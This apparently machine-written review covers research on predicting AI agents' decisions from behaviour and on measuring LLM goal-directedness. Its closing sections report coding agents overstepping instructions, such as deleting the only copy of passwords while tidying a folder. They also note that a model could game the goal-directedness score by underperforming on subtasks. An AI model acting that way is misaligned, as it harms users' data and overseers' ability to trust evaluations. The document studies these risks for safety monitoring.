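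Among the 40% of patients whose Z was already 1, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. These patients contribute 0.4 to the expected utility of treatment 1 and 0.2 to that of treatment 0. Nobody has seen the other 60% with Z at 1, so each treatment could work for anywhere from none to all of them. The expected utility is therefore between 0.4 and 1.0 for treatment 1 and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The ranges overlap, so observers can't rule out either choice.

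Bellot and colleagues give two models that fit the same data. Both divide patients into five equally common types, which observers can't tell apart. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the result of treatment 0 and the second is the result of treatment 1.

| Patient type | Usual Z | Results at usual Z | Z set to 1, first model | Z set to 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
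| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

An agent with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an agent with the second would choose treatment 0. The models make identical predictions at the usual blood pressure, so an observer could not use records from the familiar environment, however long, to tell which one the agent has.

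Equivalently, in the agent's model, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 could be as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Observers can rule out a treatment only if the other's lowest possible advantage over it is above zero, so they can't rule out either one here.

### When observers can rule out a decision

The first theorem in the paper makes this comparison general. If the agent has no information about the patient before it chooses, observers can rule out a decision d* exactly when there is an alternative d for which

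P(Z=z, Y=1 | do(d)) > P(Z=z, Y=1 | do(d*)) + 1 − P(Z=z | do(d*))

Here z is the value at which the new environment fixes Z, and Y=1 is a good result. The left side is the lowest possible utility of d, and the right side is the highest possible utility of d*. If no alternative meets the condition, some world model that fits the data makes d* the best decision. A longer formula covers agents that do have such information.

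Observers can predict the agent's choice only if the new environment resembles common cases in the old one. Suppose the treatments' success rates among patients with Z at 1 stayed the same, but these patients made up 80% of the total. Treatment 1 would then have a utility of at least 0.8 and treatment 0 at most 0.6, so observers could predict the agent's choice. They could do so whenever more than two thirds of patients had Z at 1.

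The calculation uses the results of each decision, not how often the agent made it. Observers must therefore have seen every decision at least occasionally. An agent that always gave treatment 1 would leave them with no data on treatment 0. The ranges for the agent's beliefs are also the ranges for the true effects, so observers can rule out a decision only if it really is worse. The method can therefore never predict that a grounded agent will make a mistake. It also assumes that the agent knows about the change. If the agent had no information about the second drug, it would presumably keep choosing treatment 1.

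Data from several environments can tighten the bounds. Suppose the new environment fixes both blood pressure and diet, and half of the original patients at every blood pressure level follow the diet. Only 20% of the original cases match both conditions. If the agent is also grounded in an environment where everyone follows the diet, 40% of the cases there match, and the unseen share falls from 80% to 60%. Observers can also combine the lower bound for one decision from one environment with the upper bound for another decision from a different environment.

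If observers know that the mechanism behind some variable has changed but not how, they can't rule out any choice the agent might make, whatever data they have. Some information about the new environment helps. Bellot and colleagues consider a move to older patients, 90% of whom have Z at 1 for unknown reasons. For a patient with Z at 1, the advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 could be as low as −0.55, and the advantage of treatment 0 over treatment 1 could be as low as −1, so the agent could choose either. The earlier patients with Z at 1 are an unreliable guide because the new ones may be of different types. These bounds are not always the tightest possible, so an agent may be more predictable than they imply.

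### Beliefs about fairness and harm

Observers may also want to know whether an agent believes its decisions are fair. Bellot and colleagues define an agent as intending to be fair if, according to its own model, a person's expected utility would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Suppose the average utility for women is 0.7. Observers can't tell from the data what it would have been had the same women been men. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so the difference lies between −0.7 and 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so behaviour can't show that an agent believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair.

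The proof of this result indicates that the missing information would come from an experiment that changed the attribute while leaving the person's background the same, provided that the agent was grounded in that experiment too. Researchers can change the name on a job application in this way, but not a person's sex. Bellot and colleagues also bound direct discrimination, which compares groups while holding all other variables fixed. Their formula gives a range that is at least as wide and also always includes zero.

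Beliefs about harm are easier to pin down. A decision harms a patient if the patient would have been better off under a default decision. When results are either good or bad, the expected harm is the probability that the default would have worked and the actual decision does not. The formula printed in the paper's Theorem 6 doesn't fit this definition. If both treatments always work, neither harms anyone, but the formula puts the harm at exactly 1. The proof starts from the right event and then applies the bound for a different one, that both decisions work. The rules of probability give

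max{0, E(d₀) − E(d)} ≤ harm ≤ min{E(d₀), 1 − E(d)}

where E(d) is the average utility of the decision and E(d₀) that of the default. At the usual blood pressures, the harm of choosing treatment 0 when treatment 1 is the default is therefore between 0.2 and 0.6. In both models in the table it is 0.4, because patients of types 1 and 2 lose out. The paper's broader conclusion survives the correction. Because the lower bound can be above zero, behaviour can show that an agent believes a decision does some harm, which it can't do for unfairness.

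### Imperfect agents

Real agents will not have perfectly accurate beliefs, so Bellot and colleagues recalculated the medical example for an agent whose probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1. The lowest possible advantages fell from −0.4 to −0.55 for treatment 1 and from −0.8 to −0.88 for treatment 0. They estimated the new figures by random sampling, which can miss the worst case. Moving the probabilities by the full 0.1 gives −0.6 and −0.9 instead.

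An agent may also fail to choose the best option when another is nearly as good. Observers can allow for this by ruling out a decision only if another is better by some margin. If 80% of patients had Z at 1, treatment 1 would be better by at least 0.2, so an agent that overlooks differences of up to 0.1 would still choose it.

A proxy goal is a more serious problem. Suppose the medical system has learned to pursue its own measure of health instead of the one its developers recorded. Observers assume that when the recorded result is good, there is at least a 90% probability that the agent's measure is good too. The lowest possible advantages are then −0.64 and −0.82. Bellot and colleagues take this as a sign that prediction is possible in principle when the two goals are closely related. But the formula in their example multiplies two probabilities and subtracts 1, so its result is never positive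 and observers could never use it to rule out a decision. To do that, they would also need an assumption about how often the agent's measure is good when the recorded result is bad.

Knowledge of the causal structure, by contrast, makes the agent's choice easier to predict. If observers knew that blood pressure and the result had no common cause, the patients with Z at 1 would be representative of everyone. Treatment 1 would then have a utility of 1.0 and treatment 0 a utility of 0.5, and observers could predict the choice, as long as the agent's own model had the same structure. Bellot and colleagues prove that a weaker assumption, that there is no confounding once a further variable is accounted for, narrows the ranges.

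### Use in safety

The bounds are meant to help rule out unsafe decisions before an agent enters an environment where nobody can test it thoroughly. If observers can rule out every dangerous decision, they have a safety guarantee. Weak predictability does not guarantee safety, because the one decision they can rule out may be harmless. Being unable to rule out a dangerous decision could be a reason to monitor the agent more closely, although the paper does not develop this idea. This would happen often, because the bounds allow for every model that fits the data, however far-fetched. Bellot and colleagues contrast this with work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who weigh competing theories by their probability. On their conference poster, Bellot and colleagues describe their bounds as the limit of what a purely data-driven approach can predict about a competent agent, and hope that this will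 encourage more causal modelling in AI safety.

The paper contains proofs and worked examples but no tests on real AI systems, so it doesn't show whether any language model or robot is grounded closely enough, or consistent enough, for the bounds to hold. The theorems assume unlimited data and don't cover feedback, such as when an agent's decisions change which patients it sees later. They also don't apply to an agent that refuses certain actions whatever their expected utility, and they don't use an agent's statements about what it would do, since these may not match its actions. Researchers could test the bounds directly by observing an agent in one environment, calculating which decisions the theorems rule out in a second one, and counting how often the agent makes them.

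## Do language models use their full abilities towards a given goal?

The theorem about world models and the bounds on behaviour both concern agents that pursue a goal about as well as they can. A language model may not do that, even if it has the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests how far such models use their abilities towards a goal stated in the prompt, a tendency called goal-directedness. Everitt led the study with Cristina Gârbacea of the University of Chicago, and Bellot was one of the co-authors.

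Success on a task is a poor measure of whether a model uses its full abilities, because it also depends on how good those abilities are. If a model has to find the tallest toy blocks and picks the wrong ones, it may be bad at measuring, or it may be able to measure well but stop after one rough reading. Much of the earlier work on goal-directedness in AI looked only at how well a system achieved a goal, which can't distinguish these two cases.

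### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

where each term is an average over many runs. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. To use invented numbers, random towers average 15 cm, the model would average 17 cm if it used its full ability, and its actual towers average 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

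A score of 1 means the model fully used its ability, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated the model's ability. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 with mediocre towers if it fully uses the ability it has.

### The block-building tests

The tests take place in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. The model acts through text commands. One command measures a block, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves the typical error, and the instructions say that there is no limit on readings. There are four main tasks:

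- **Information Gathering:** measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive Effort:** given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Five blocks allow 15 divisions.
- **Plan and Execute:** solve the same puzzle and also build the towers. The environment replaces 20% of actions with random ones and adds an irrelevant Wikipedia excerpt to 20% of its replies.
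- **Combined:** do the same without being given the heights.

To estimate ability, Everitt and colleagues tested each model separately on parts of these tasks, such as estimating one block's height, listing possible divisions or building a specified pair of towers, and then combined the results by simulation. For Information Gathering, the simulation takes a set of true heights and adds errors sampled from those the model made in the separate height test. It then picks the two blocks that appear tallest and records their true combined height. The average over 10,000 repetitions is the performance expected if the model measures as carefully as it did in the separate test.

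They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks. They left out runs that did not finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. They also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but the results don't cover these models because they often made up the environment's replies.

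### Less careful measurement in larger tasks

Most models did not use their full abilities, even with so few blocks. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more readings. It took no more, and the towers it built were not the best possible.

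Taking fewer readings can be sensible. In a run with four blocks, the same model measured the two most promising blocks four times each and the other two once each, and built the tallest possible tower. But the score depends on the finished tower, not the number of readings, and most models built worse towers than their ability to measure blocks allowed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the gap was too small for Everitt and colleagues to be certain. Neither was perfect on Plan and Execute, but both scored very high because they built about as accurately as when building was their only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost flawlessly when that was their only task but did no better than the other models on the full task, so they scored lower.

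Models often do worse as a conversation gets longer, which could also explain these results. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length is not the whole explanation, though Gemini 1.5 Flash struggled with long conversations in some settings.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Results from two other tests, including one of whether a model would rebuild a tower after it fell, were mostly consistent with that order. This suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model, but the evidence comes from eight models in one environment.

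### Encouragement and effort

Everitt and colleagues also changed the prompt for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. They write that the model was still far below its full ability with the encouraging prompt. This claim is hard to reconcile with their finding that the model was already close to full goal-directedness on the task, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear.

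*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) later also found that discouragement affects models more reliably than encouragement. In tests of five models of about the same generation, telling a model that a task was futile or meaningless consistently reduced its effort and performance, while encouragement, such as a promised reward of $1,000, had mixed effects.

A direct request for effort works better. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven newer models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. An explicit appeal to do well improved the writing in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, and a panel of AI judges preferred the result 77% of the time. This suggests that an ordinary request does not bring out a model's best work, although the better texts were also often longer, and the judges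 tended to like longer texts. When success would bring about an outcome the model had ranked highly, the judges preferred its work to work done for a low-ranked one only 51% of the time.

### What the score assumes

The calculation is accurate only if the subtasks reveal a model's true ability. If a model also makes little effort on the subtasks, the estimate of its ability is too low and its goal-directedness looks too high. This probably happened to some extent. In one height-estimation run, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three readings, although its only task was to find the height. Everitt and colleagues also use the number of readings in this subtask as a second measure of goal-directedness, so the subtask can't be a test of ability alone. The score is better understood as comparing a model's effort on a large task with its effort on small ones.

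A model must also understand how the parts fit together, or a planning failure will look like a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues concluded from the logs that the models nearly always had the right approach. But on three of the four tasks, the researchers had to add a hint that the first division a model thought of might not be the best. They acknowledge that one toy environment is not enough and suggest testing hundreds of tasks in tens of domains. Many tasks don't divide neatly into parts, so researchers would have to assume that scores from other tasks carry over to them.

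Other goals may compete with the one in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, a 2026 study, supports this explanation. It attributes agents' weak exploration mainly to developers typically optimising them to finish a task in as few interactions as possible. A model could therefore score low because it is pursuing several goals effectively and the measure covers only one of them.

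### Newer models

Much more capable models have since replaced the eight in the study. More recent experiments use different measures, but some have found similar weaknesses. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose which of two peers to delegate work to in each of 50 rounds. They usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse of the two.

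Li, Krishnan and Padman (*Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, 2026) tested whether systems that understand a situation also act correctly in it. They asked 18 systems factual questions about 19,663 situations from simulated households, customer service, web navigation and other settings, and separately asked what to do next in each situation. GPT-6.1, the most accurate, chose a correct action 88% of the time. In 85% of its errors, it had answered every factual question about the situation correctly.

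These errors don't necessarily show weak goal-directedness, because the questions may have missed a relevant fact, and combining facts is itself an ability. Li and colleagues generated situations in which the facts were enough to determine the right action. Some models could read every fact, and could always choose the right action when given a list of the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to do both at once. The models in the block tests may have had the same difficulty, which the formula would count as a failure to use their abilities.

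### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise an earlier measure by Matt MacDermott, Everitt and others, which is based on how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour. They imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Random wandering is then as good a way to get cheese as any other, so the mouse's behaviour can't show whether it is looking for cheese. They say that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory avoid such problems, because it takes ability into account. Here, full use of ability and random behaviour give the same result, so the formula would divide by zero and give no score, which is at least better than a misleading score.

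Deciding which goal a system has is harder. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or any food. Similarly, a model that measures each block once may be poorly directed towards building the tallest tower but fully directed towards building a fairly tall one in a few steps. Everitt and colleagues can reply that they chose the goal in advance and only measure how well the model serves it. This is a good defence of the score as a description of behaviour, but it doesn't show what, if anything, the model is trying to do.

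Rajcic and Søgaard add that the calculations become impractical when several agents respond to one another, because each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. They are also sceptical of looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and a second program could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is weak evidence about language models, since the networks were tiny and a different method might have succeeded. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, and accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

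### Looking inside the model

Bellot's bounds show that behaviour alone leaves an agent's beliefs uncertain. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also examined a model's internal activity. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with public weights, move to a goal square on a grid that it could see in full as text. They ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares.

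The model made optimal moves 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. But when a grid contained a key and no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

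They then trained a probe, a small network, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it was poor at locating walls. On the reconstructed grids, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one, so many failures may have come from a poor internal picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

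Some of that 57.9% is probably luck, because two of the four directions are often equally good. The model's moves also fit the real grid (about 87%) better than they fit the recovered map. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity at a single layer, the model's choices didn't change, so it is uncertain whether the model uses the information the probe found.

In a follow-up, *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found failures that an inaccurate map can't explain. They studied 3,194 decisions by the same model and estimated how much worse each action was than the best one, given the model's apparent beliefs and preferences. This gap shrank from 0.467 to 0.268 after the model had reasoned, even though the location recovered by their probes became less precise. In three cases, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked but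 walked into the wall anyway. The size of the gap is uncertain because their estimate of the model's preferences predicted only 45% of its choices in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Too little and too much

Everitt and colleagues want developers to use their measure to monitor new models. More goal-directed models can probably work more independently, and many scenarios of serious harm from AI involve a system that deceives people or seeks power to achieve a goal. The measure could also help developers choose how agentic to make a system. People often want only partial goal-directedness from one another too. For example, they accept that others try to make money, but not that they commit fraud to do it.

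Bellot and coauthors acknowledge that developers could train models directly for a high goal-directedness score, which would make the models riskier. They think the benefit of understanding goal-directedness better outweighs this risk, because developers already have many reasons and ways to make models more goal-directed. That seems right, but such training could also make the measure less reliable. A model can raise its score by doing worse on the subtasks, since this lowers the estimate of its ability.

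By 2026, developers were also reporting agents that went too far. OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after seeing new kinds of failure, and explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that persistence gives such models more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Lim and Neo audited three recent coding models in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026). They found that the models did not overstep their instructions severely on average, but sometimes treated a question about code as a request to change it.

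*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured such overreach in about 7,500 runs across 500 scenarios with harmless requests. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and some agents delete the only copy of important passwords along with the rubbish. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product, so testing the model alone would miss much of the risk.

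The goal-directedness score might not reveal this problem either. An agent that deletes the passwords while tidying the folder could still score 1 if the researchers only measure how much rubbish it removes. If they define the goal as tidying the folder without losing anything important, the same agent would score lower. To use the measure for safety, developers would need to include such limits in the goal or test for them separately.
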